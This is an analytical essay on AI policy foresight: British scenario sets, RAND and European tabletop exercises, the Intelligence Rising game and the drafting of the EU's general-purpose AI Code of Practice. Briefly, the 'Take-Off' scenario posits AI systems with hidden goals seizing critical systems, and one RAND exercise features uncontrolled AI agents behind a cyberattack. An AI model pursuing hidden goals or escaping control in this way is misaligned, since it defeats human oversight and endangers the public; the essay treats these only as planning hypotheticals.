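The team first chose five "critical uncertainties", factors that will strongly affect the future of AI but are hard to predict. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025) lists them as the capability of AI systems, who owns and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how far countries cooperate. For each uncertainty, the team defined two extreme but plausible outcomes. One outcome from each of the five makes a possible future, so the number of futures is:

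2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

Some of the 32 futures make little sense. It is hard to imagine everybody relying on AI all day if it barely improves, for example. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains that the team checked every outcome against every other to find such contradictions. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight futures, because the other three uncertainties can still combine in 2 × 2 × 2 ways. Four such judgements can be enough to reduce the 32 futures to the 13 that the team kept, so a few decisions about what is plausible may have shaped most of the list.

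Experts then voted for the five scenarios they considered most diverse and informative, rather than the most likely ones.

The team worked fast to have results ready for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and it acknowledged that it might have missed evidence or perspectives. It also deliberately avoided largely favourable scenarios. As a result, no scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation on the office's scale of 1 to 5, and the only 3 belongs to the scenario in which AI disappoints. Officials therefore could not test a treaty-based policy in a future where AI was powerful and countries worked together.

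### The 2026 update and the missing British policies

The office produced a new set with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and published it in June 2026. AI had changed a good deal in the meantime. The office cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of software tasks leading models can complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

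The update has six uncertainties because the team separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI. A country could use AI almost everywhere and still lose few jobs, which the old set could not show clearly.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Use is limited, the economy gains little, and security measures contain most harms |
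| Open Frontier | The same | Open-weight models come close to closed ones, many countries compete, and malicious use is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms, the labour market adapts, and allies agree on safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Two American companies dominate, and unemployment reaches the level of a recession |
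| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The United States and China race each other, and AI systems with hidden goals gain control of critical systems |

The office added Augmented Growth, which has no equivalent in the 2023 set, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It scores 5 for global cooperation, which fills the earlier gap.

None of the scenarios includes any action by the British government. If a scenario assumed that a British licensing law had succeeded, a team using that scenario to test such a law would conclude that it worked. Leaving out British policy lets teams test every option from the same starting point. Other governments do act in the scenarios. In Augmented Growth, for example, the US government uses a range of policies to influence the leading AI companies.

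Assuming that the government does nothing until 2030 makes the scenarios gloomier than what officials should expect, and the office itself called this assumption implausible. The scenarios also cannot show whether intervention is necessary. One of the key findings in 2026 is that AI could cause serious harms "without government intervention", but the team had written no matching scenarios in which Britain intervenes. Better evidence comes from the experts consulted in 2023, most of whom thought that governments would have to act.

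The office gives no probabilities for its scenarios, whereas Metaculus had used its four futures for 2030 to generate questions that forecasters could answer with numbers.

### How a policy team runs a stress test

The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual for officials, explains how to test a policy against a set of scenarios. The office's *Policy Stress-testing* (2024) contains an agenda lasting two hours and 25 minutes, including a break.

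1. The facilitator spends 20 minutes presenting the scenarios and gives out a one-page summary of each.
2. The team takes ten minutes to agree on what the policy is and what it should achieve.
3. Participants split into groups, ideally one for each scenario, and spend an hour imagining that the world is as described. Each group labels every policy option "robust", "redundant" or "in need of modification" and prepares to explain why. Nobody may change the scenario to make a policy work better.
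4. The groups report back for half an hour, and the facilitator enters their verdicts in a table with the options down the side and the scenarios across the top.

An option that works in every scenario can go ahead. If an option works in only some, the team can modify it or keep it as a contingency plan. If it works in none, the team needs to rethink it.

Experts help write the scenarios, but the policy is judged mainly by the people responsible for it, who may not know much about AI. They have an interest in finding that their own idea is robust. The office warns facilitators about groupthink and defensiveness, and New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2019) lists confirmation bias as the method's limitation. Inviting people from other teams helps reduce these problems.

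The manual recommends at most 16 participants because larger groups struggle to reach consensus. Dividing 16 people among five AI scenarios leaves about three for each, so one confident colleague could easily decide a group's verdict. A team with more time could give each scenario to two separate groups and compare their verdicts.

The labels can also cause confusion. The manual's negative verdict is "redundant", but the blank grid in the Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) uses "will not work". A law requiring model testing is redundant if every company already tests its models, and it doesn't work if companies can ignore it. A minister might drop the law in the first case and strengthen it in the second, so the team should agree on a meaning before it starts.

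### An illustration: testing models before release

The following proposal and verdicts are invented. Suppose Britain plans to make developers give AISI access to each frontier model 30 days before releasing it to British users. If AISI finds a severe risk, ministers can delay the release. If a model would greatly help criminals carry out cyberattacks, the plan is meant to keep it off the British market until its developer has fixed the problem.

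The first group works in Augmented Growth, where several American companies develop the leading models. These companies want British customers, so most would probably comply. One member objects that the law is redundant because allied countries already share safety standards. The others reply that compliance is only partial and hard to confirm, so an independent British test would still find problems. They call both parts of the proposal robust.

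The second group works in the Open Frontier scenario, in which companies in many countries compete, most businesses use cheap open-weight models, and Western regulators have little influence over the leading Chinese ones. If ministers delay a model, anyone can still download it from a foreign website and remove its safeguards. Law-abiding British firms would wait for permission while criminals used the model anyway. AISI would also have far more models to test.

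| Part of the proposal | Augmented Growth | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| AISI tests models before release | Robust | Modify: test the most widely used models quickly, even after release |
| Ministers can delay a release | Robust | Will not work for open-weight models |

The team can now split the proposal. Money for AISI's testing is useful in both futures. The power to delay a release is useful mainly for closed models, so the team might limit it to those and spend more on protecting hospitals and utilities from attacks that use open models.

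Whether the power is worth having at all depends on something the workshop cannot supply. Say that officials value it at +10 in Augmented Growth and at −4 in Open Frontier, where it holds up honest firms for nothing. If these were the only possible futures and p were the chance of Augmented Growth, the power would be worthwhile when:

10 × p > 4 × (1 − p), or p > 29%

A stress test can help officials argue about the 10 and the 4, but they need a forecast for p, or at least need to admit openly that they are guessing.

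The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, recommends a more demanding exercise in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. A proposal's supporters have to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better, and the group thinks supporters of many proposals would find this difficult. Supporters of the delay power, for example, would have to describe how a developer in another country comes to obey a British minister.

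The Government Office for Science calls a single workshop "rough and ready" and says that a complex policy may need several.

### Who has used the British scenarios?

The Government Office for Science says that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. But it does not seem to have named a department that used them or a policy that changed as a result, and public examples are hard to find. AISI and the technology department were involved in the update, which suggests that at least two organisations thought the scenarios worth having.

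In one documented workshop, the office ran a stress test for the Environment Agency and the environment department on how to make environmental monitoring, such as networks of sensors, more resilient. The test used four scenarios about the future of wireless technology. This shows that departments take part in such tests, but not that anyone has tested an AI policy in this way.

A department testing an unannounced policy has good reason to keep quiet about it. The Government Office for Science also points out that the benefit may be avoiding a bad idea, and that it is hard to prove afterwards that thinking about the future led to a particular decision. Both are fair explanations, but outsiders still cannot check the claim that these exercises are widely used. When a department publishes a policy, it could add a short note on which options it tested, against which scenarios, and what it changed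 as a result.

The office now wants the 2026 set to be a shared baseline for the whole government. Departments would then plan for the same futures, which should make their policies more consistent, but they would also overlook the same possibilities. For example, the scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use. The office accepts that use could stay low even with very capable AI if laws or public distrust hold it back, but a department that expects this would have to write its own scenario.

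### A day in Ottawa

A Canadian workshop went from scenarios to recommendations in one day. On 26 March 2025, the think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, brought together about 30 people in Ottawa. The participants, who included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, met under the Chatham House Rule.

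Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five futures for 2030 in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The futures differ in how capable AI is, whether people can control it, and how many developers lead. AI progress stalls in the mildest one. Three involve superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities.

They sort policies into two groups. "No regrets" policies, such as whistleblower protection and a system for monitoring AI incidents, would help in most or all of the futures. "Necessary bets", such as an international agreement to stop developing superintelligence, matter mainly in one future. Governments would normally adopt the first group and only prepare the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that AI may advance too suddenly for that, so governments may need to adopt both as soon as possible.

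Some of the bets conflict. In the stalled future, the recommended bet is to promote rapid adoption of AI by removing regulatory obstacles. In the next one, where AI is more advanced but still short of human level, one bet is to set international limits on how much of society AI may automate. A government could draft both laws in advance, but to choose which to bring into force, it would need a view on which future is coming.

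The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. This finding partly reflects the organisers' choice of scenarios, which were meant to bring out neglected risks. Their stronger argument, which does not depend on the workshop, is that credible scientists consider such systems possible and that being unprepared could be disastrous.

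Cass-Beggs and da Mota also did not limit their list to politically feasible policies, reasoning that a crisis can quickly change what is acceptable. The two Delphi panels, by contrast, had treated feasibility as half of the question.

### Simulated meetings of the US National Security Council

RAND has tried to create the pressure of such a crisis in advance. Its "Day After" exercise format is decades old. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* mentions that the format was used to study nuclear proliferation before RAND applied it to attacks on information systems. The recent series of exercises concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many people define as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. RAND started the series on its own initiative and paid for it partly with philanthropic gifts.

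RAND's Girven reports that the team ran 52 exercises in about a year, using nine scenarios and taking more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per exercise, that averages 13 or 14 players each. The website of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of exercises in the "hundreds".

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which recommends a course of action to the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything the scenario does not mention stays as it is today. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players, who discuss what the events mean and what the president should do. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they have to decide again.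 Note-takers record which questions the players struggled with and which capabilities and plans they lacked.

Smith and colleagues ran one scenario four times in 2025. It begins with a large cyberattack of unknown origin. In the second turn, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible.

In all four runs, the players' advice depended on who they thought was behind the attack. They wanted to deter further aggression if it was China, but wanted China's help with containment if it was an AI system that nobody controlled. The United States could hardly do both at once. The dependence on attribution is probably the most useful result of the exercise, because it shows what a government most needs to find out, and a government can invest in finding it out faster. The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protection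 for critical infrastructure.

They found many other gaps. The government had no detailed plan for such an attack, too little ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and no good way to coordinate with the companies that make and run machines to shut them down selectively. In two runs the players discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether civilians should help by disabling dangerous machines themselves.

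The players were less senior than the setting suggests. All 11 players in one run were current or former US officials, but only six of the 39 in the other three runs were, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Analysts can spot a missing plan as well as ministers can, but their choices are a weaker guide to how a real cabinet would behave.

Predd, Chessen and Smith ran six exercises, reported in *Infinite Potential* (2025), in which players first heard that China had started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then heard that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. The players had no reliable way to check either technical claim, and they drew opposite conclusions from the same briefing. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who worried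 most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues ran ten exercises with 119 participants on biological risks from the misuse of AI (*Infinite Potential*, 2026). Participants gave the highest priority to better surveillance and early warning of biological threats. They debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, a choice that anyone drafting a law on open-weight models also faces.

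Lists of missing capabilities have a similar weakness to the generous desirability ratings in the Delphi studies. Smith and colleagues' report describes seven capabilities and five plans that the government might develop, but the players did not have to pay for any of them or choose between them. Note-takers also recorded capabilities that the discussion only implied would be useful, so some items may be the analysts' interpretation of what players needed.

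The exercises include only the government, although the players kept needing something from companies. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research to examine what businesses and civil society could do where governments are too slow.

### Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France

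The European exercises had more senior players. RAND Europe, AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues published the results in July 2026 in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

In the first turn, criminals use a fictional frontier model for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. The players can pressure the company, but only by admitting a failure and damaging a business they had treated as a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model with the same capabilities and few safeguards, so pressuring the first company no longer helps.

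The officials lost time debating what they were facing because nobody had decided beforehand when a series of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. A threshold could be quite simple, such as a rule that the cabinet meets whenever attacks interrupt emergency care in two regions on the same day. The best number is debatable, but officials can debate it before an attack without delaying the response.

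The players also had no trustworthy independent assessment of the model, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Shamir and colleagues suggest that public funding and government contracts could give officials the leverage to demand more information. The players had no up-to-date review of which infrastructure was most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis.

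An exercise can reveal gaps in a policy because written policies rarely need to specify who should call whom. A ministry may assume that the security services can evaluate a dangerous model, while the security services assume that the ministry has an agreement with the developer. They discover the misunderstanding when they are in the same room with 20 minutes to make a decision. How far the exercise reflects a country's real capacities still depends on the script. For example, the lack of an independent assessment is a finding if the officials could not think of a body to call, but not if the organisers wrote it into the scenario.

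The need for governments to assess AI models themselves came up in the European sessions and in the first two American scenarios, with different players and crises. That makes the finding more convincing than if it had come from only one session, although RAND helped to design all of these exercises.

### Would a plan have helped?

These exercises do not show that filling a gap would improve the outcome. To test that, organisers would have to give only some groups a crisis plan and compare the groups' decisions. Smith and colleagues propose a step towards this, with future runs in which players can quickly identify the attacker or criticise a plan written in advance.

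More runs make it easier to distinguish a plan's effect from chance. Suppose that organisers run an exercise four times and give the plan to two groups chosen at random, and only those two groups respond well. If the plan made no difference, the chance of this match would be one in six, because there are six ways to choose two groups out of four. With ten runs, five of them with the plan, the chance of a perfect match would be one in 252. The series of ten on biological risks was therefore large enough for this kind of test, if the effect was strong and the organisers kept everything else the same. In the four cyberattack runs, the organisers made small changes to the scenario as they went along.

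Even a clean result would apply only to the crisis in the exercise. A plan might help officials in a cyberattack but mislead them in a financial panic. A policy's average effect depends on how often each kind of crisis happens, but organisers choose crises for what players can learn from them rather than sampling them from the real world.

### Lessons from 43 games

The longest record comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses its AI research and up to two policy actions, which it can keep secret. The facilitator then determines the outcome, sometimes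 by rolling a die.

The facilitators report that companies tended to stress safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments usually reacted late. Theft of model weights or secret research methods was one of the most common events, and teams that had failed to secure their systems were often shocked late in the game to find that their earlier successes might no longer matter. Good outcomes almost always required competitors to cooperate, but even teams that signed an agreement found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common. The facilitators came to believe that the best outcomes often require agreements that guarantee each state's autonomy, because a state that expected to lose everything might attack first.

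Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to collect these lessons carefully. A co-author who had not run any games gave each of the three facilitators notes on the games that facilitator had run. Each facilitator wrote a separate list, and the group then sorted the answers together. But the facilitators had helped design the game and had compared experiences for years, so their opinions are not independent. The group also had standard written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

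The game is set in a race, so its results are not evidence that a race will happen. It is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. All five conference games were held at effective altruism events, and many members of that community work on AI risk. The other 38 groups included students, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, but the list has no category for government. The lessons are therefore mainly about how people interested in AI think governments would act.

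The facilitators observed players portraying the Chinese government as at least as serious about AI safety as the American one. But the players were mostly from Europe and the United States, and the facilitators doubted that their confident role-play was accurate. Even American players found it hard to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one. For an official preparing for talks with Beijing, the observation is therefore evidence of what Western players believe about the Chinese government.

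How often an event occurs in these games is not a reliable estimate of its real probability, because it depends on the rules, the players and the facilitator. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computer chips led China to seize chip factories in Taiwan, but a different design could double that share or reduce it to zero.

The 43 games cannot be used to rank policies either. In 2023 the designers introduced a version with a "policy tree" that reflected recent research on how to govern frontier AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games played with that version out of their analysis.

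In 2019 the designers made AI advance faster in the exercise than their own median estimates, partly so that players would consider that progress might surprise them. By 2024 they found that this faster pace had been closer to reality than their 2019 estimates.

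## European Union: expert ratings, the Code of Practice and the 2026 Expert Forum

In the exercises that RAND Europe helped to run, officials had no independent assessment of the model behind the attacks and had to rely on its developer. Whether developers should have to obtain such an assessment before release had already been one of the most disputed questions in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary text, published in July 2025, that shows how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. (A provider is the company that puts a model on the market, usually its developer.)

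Experts had a more direct role here than in the British or American cases, because 13 of them wrote the Code. Another group of researchers meanwhile surveyed 76 experts on which measures the Code should contain.

### How 37 measures became 27

The AI Act's strictest rules for these models concern "systemic risk", a large-scale danger to public health, security, fundamental rights or society that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then assess and reduce the risk, but the Act leaves much of the method to the Code.

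*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* was an attempt to supply evidence in time to inform the Code of Practice. Risto Uuk, who heads EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), published it with five colleagues on 14 November 2024, the day the first draft of the Code came out. FLI, which had co-run the AI Pathways workshop the year before, also applied to help draft the Code, as Coulter (2024) reported for Reuters.

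Uuk's team collected possible measures from the literature and tested an early list of 37 on 15 people attending a workshop in California on 14 June 2024, at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Before the workshop, the attendees rated how much each measure would reduce systemic risk over the next five years, defining risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Red lines that would halt development, third-party audits and whistleblower protection were among the five measures they rated highest. Internal ethics reviews and "dual control", a rule that at least two people must approve critical decisions, were among the five lowest. No measure was rated "extremely effective" by a majority, and in the discussion people argued for combining several measures. One attendee thought audits would be powerful only if somebody defined acceptable risk and kept models that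 failed the audits off the market.

The team then shortened the list. A comparison of the two versions shows that it dropped six measures, merged nine others into three and added two:

37 − 6 − 9 + 3 + 2 = 27

Merging measures can make a weak one look better supported. The item "risk-focused governance structures" combined five earlier items: board risk committees, chief risk officers, internal audits, ethics reviews and dual control. It later made the study's list of eight priorities, although the workshop group had put two of its five parts near the bottom. An official who reads that result as advice to require ethics boards may be adopting the part that experts valued least.

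### What the 76 experts agreed on

In August 2024 the team invited 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Seventy-six completed the survey, and another 29 started it but did not finish. The panel had 31 academics, 30 people from non-profit organisations, six from industry and nine others. Only a quarter lived in the EU, while about 41 per cent lived in the United States.

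The experts rated how much they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each of four systemic risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and other public-health risks, and harmful bias. The ranges below show how many experts agreed, from the risk with the fewest to the risk with the most.

| Measure | Experts who agreed that it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
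| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Risk-focused governance structures | 59–79% |
| Red lines set by a third party | 51–78% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

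The wide range for filtering suggests that it works much better against some dangers than others. A filter can search for a virus's genetic sequence, for example, but a gradual distortion of public debate would be hard to detect this way.

Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits, more than chose any other measure. Many valued outside scrutiny because a company may overlook risks it would rather not find.

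The shortage of industry experts has a limited effect on these results. About 12 per cent of invited industry experts took part, compared with 29 per cent of those from non-profits. If industry experts had taken part at the non-profit rate, the panel would have had about nine more of them. Even if all nine had doubted that audits work, agreement would have fallen only from 62–87 per cent to about 55–78 per cent. This calculation can't correct for people who were never invited. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they had no experts on AI's effects on the creative industries, labour markets or education.

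Some respondents had also taken part in other cases. Atte Ojanen led the Demos Helsinki study, Haydn Belfield co-wrote the Oxford paper on a British bill, and Elizabeth Seger signed the Bellagio text. Some of the agreement between these groups therefore comes from the same people.

### The assumption of a competent regulator

The survey told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This focused them on what a measure could achieve, but excluded most of the reasons it might fail. RAND's American panel, which had no such instruction, put mandatory audits among the least promising options. Both panels could be right, because RAND's experts also had to judge whether such a law was feasible.

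The feasibility figures also need careful reading. The survey treated experts as accepting that a measure was technically feasible unless they ticked "not feasible", a box meant for measures whose science was too immature. By that count, at least 91 per cent accepted each measure, and 98 per cent accepted audits. Experts who thought audits were possible but too expensive had no reason to tick the box. In their written comments, experts mentioned a lack of standard evaluation methods and the difficulty of finding independent, qualified auditors.

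Uuk's team concedes that the results may overstate the practical effect of some measures, and that experts who agreed a measure works did not necessarily support it, since the survey largely left out costs. The team still recommends that regulation mandate independent audits. To justify such a mandate, a government would need to know not only the ratings but also what audits cost and whether its regulator could supervise them.

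### Thirteen drafters and nearly 1,000 participants

The European Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for these models, called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened a consultation that drew 427 submissions. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and company governance. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, who had reviewed the British government's 2023 discussion paper, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

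Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's account of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They came from AI companies, other industries, civil society, copyright holders' groups and universities. After each draft, the working groups met online, and participants could comment there or in writing within about two weeks. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, the first on 23 October. The chairs separately met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

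The European Commission used its *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) to ask participants for an opinion rating on each measure in the first draft. According to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The process had rounds and feedback, like a Delphi study, but the chairs revised the text instead of the participants revising their answers. The chairs could therefore keep or drop a measure against the opinion of most participants.

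The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the final Code appeared on 10 July (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission's enforcement powers, including demands for information and model recalls, would begin a year later.

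### External assessment in four versions

The chairs changed the rule on external assessment in every draft.

| Version | What a provider had to do before release | When it could skip outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" | Left as an open question |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Use outside assessors for some systemic risks | If it could show that the model added no risk to those already on the EU market and had enough expertise itself, or if it could find no qualified assessor |
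| Third draft, March 2025 | Obtain outside assessments by default | If the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" under set criteria |
| Final text, July 2025 | Have outside evaluators test the model by default | If the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) combined the broad duty with questions for participants about when testing before release would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and who would count as an appropriate evaluator in such a young industry.

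Some participants wanted stricter requirements for external assessment, and others wanted it to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few assessors and that the rule could become a "de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company could not release a model until an outside assessor agreed. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* limited the duty to certain cases and let providers reject an assessor's conclusions as long as they recorded the disagreement in their report to the AI Office. A note in the draft describes the new wording as a "direct response to feedback".

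The workshop attendee in California warned of a similar situation, in which a company releases a model even though it failed an audit. The AI Office would at least learn of the disagreement, but only when the model is released.

The third draft made external assessment the default again. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed the change because providers would find it harder to exempt themselves, but thought the draft as a whole had become much weaker. Some technology industry bodies still called the external assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*.

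### Should a rule wait for the assessors?

Two papers on the third draft set out the disagreement. In *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argue that a company that tests its own model is writing and marking its own exam. They point out that EU law requires outside checks for products as ordinary as syringes and boilers, and that the largest online platforms undergo an independent audit every year. Outside checks on models would also benefit small European firms, which build products on these models but lack the bargaining power to demand proof of safety from a supplier such as Google.

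*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues against compulsory external assessments. It cites Recital 114 of the AI Act, which allows internal or external testing as appropriate, and concludes that a code for complying with the Act cannot demand more than the Act does. It adds that few outsiders can assess these risks, that no standards yet exist for judging their tests, and that compulsory assessments would take up the time of limited safety staff.

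Both sides accept that qualified assessors are scarce. The industry paper treats the shortage as a reason to keep assessment voluntary, whereas Soder and Oueslati expect that requiring assessment would create demand and bring new assessors into the market. They would exempt a provider only if it had searched for four weeks and found nobody.

The second draft and the industry paper were far apart on outside assessment. The second draft required a provider to use outside assessors if its model might add risk *or* if it lacked the expertise to judge. The industry paper would merely encourage outside assessment, and only if the model added risk, the provider lacked the expertise *and* it could find a qualified assessor. A large company with a good internal team would never meet the second condition, so the paper would not encourage it to seek outside assessment, however dangerous its model was.

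According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, the final text exempts providers that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, as well as models that are "similarly safe" to a compliant one. Soder and Oueslati proposed something similar to the exemption for providers, but the Code's second draft already included a version of it three months before their paper.

The "similarly safe" test depends on the choice of baseline, as NTIA's test for open models did. Under the second draft, a provider could compare its new model with any model already on the EU market. If that older model was dangerous, an equally dangerous new one could have avoided outside assessment. The final version is stricter because the older model must have been shown to comply.

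### Did the experts change the text?

The second draft provides better evidence of influence than most of the earlier cases because it links a specific change to the comments that led to it. But it identifies the commenters only as "providers" and "other stakeholders" and gives no numbers, so readers can't tell whether the providers' objections came from five companies or thirty.

The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* credit feedback from "providers, civil society, and independent experts". In non-binding advice, they also urge the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, a figure they take from another group of experts, and to review the chapter regularly, perhaps every two years. The Demos Helsinki panel had likewise put resources for enforcement first.

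They also warn that they wrote the chapter for only about five to 15 providers. The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations may soon cover hundreds of models, so rules designed for the largest laboratories could apply to much smaller companies unless the Commission changes the threshold.

The 76-expert survey's influence is harder to establish. Risk assessment and incident reporting, two of its leading measures, are in the final chapter, but the AI Act already required both. The drafters did not always adopt the panel's favoured measures when these went beyond the Act. The survey described red lines set by a third party, whereas the Code has each company define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. The survey's incident-reporting measure also included near misses, which the Code's second draft only encouraged companies to report.

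Audits look like a better candidate, but the AI Office's consultation had already raised them in summer 2024, before the survey results existed. If the drafters learned of the survey early, it was probably through people involved in both. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair, co-wrote the paper, though it states that the work was unrelated to the Code and began before he joined. Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair, reviewed the paper, and a third, Marta Ziosi, had answered the survey.

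### The dispute over access

Campaigners and industry lawyers both complained that the drafting process gave the other side too much influence.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, published their investigation in April 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers. It reports that 15 of the companies on the list for the provider workshops, nearly half, were American. About 350 other organisations had no access to those workshops, and sources said they never received the promised minutes.

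In the larger meetings, these organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where others could vote for them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting, so they reacted to speakers with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. According to one participant, the organisers said at that point that only minor changes were still possible.

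The investigation also connects companies' access with changes in the text. Google and Microsoft, using identical wording, asked the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the list of systemic risks to a list of optional ones, and the third draft did so. Several copyright duties became promises to make "reasonable efforts". In the survey, by contrast, experts had judged every measure against four risks, including harmful bias.

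Yann Padova and Sebastian Thess, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, made the opposite complaint in an article for IAPP (2024). They calculated that providers made up only about 4 per cent of the participants, although the Code's duties fall on them. They read the Act as giving providers a right to take part in the drafting and letting others only support it. They also thought that the chairs were too academic, and that a code without enough practical knowledge would attract few signatures. In January 2025, Google similarly complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers.

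Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

The second half of that reply is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of the process. The Commission describes the provider workshops as an addition to the plenary and justifies them by calling providers the Code's "main addressees". This is a reasonable argument for separate meetings, because a company knows best whether it can carry out a test in the time allowed, but the Commission is also admitting that providers had an extra channel. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise. The AI Act had not obliged the Commission to include civil society,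 but the Commission included it anyway, while giving providers direct access to the chairs.

Providers may have had influence even though they made up only 4 per cent of the 1,000 participants, or about 40. They were too few to win a vote, but the chairs were not counting votes. Providers could also refuse to sign the Code, which would be nearly useless without the leading developers. It could still work without a civil society group such as Reporters Without Borders, which walked out. Companies would have had this advantage even if there had been no private workshops.

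The effect of the extra access is harder to show. The drafters changed the provisions on discrimination after the companies asked them to, but they may have had a legal reason, since the Act ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities. On external assessment, the third draft moved away from what industry wanted. One non-profit source told the campaigners that industry had resisted outside evaluation much less fiercely than the copyright rules, which may partly explain the difference.

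Critics on both sides distrusted the consultants the Commission had hired to support the process. Padova and Thess warned in 2024 against letting outside firms screen participants' comments, and two campaign groups later heard from insiders that the consultants did review or summarise written comments. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes the complaint the groups prepared for the European Ombudsman. They objected that one consultancy, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft deploy its AI products and that another belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. An academic the groups consulted said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Still, whoever summarises hundreds of submissions helps decide which objections the drafters notice, so the Commission could have settled much of the argument by publishing the summaries alongside the originals.

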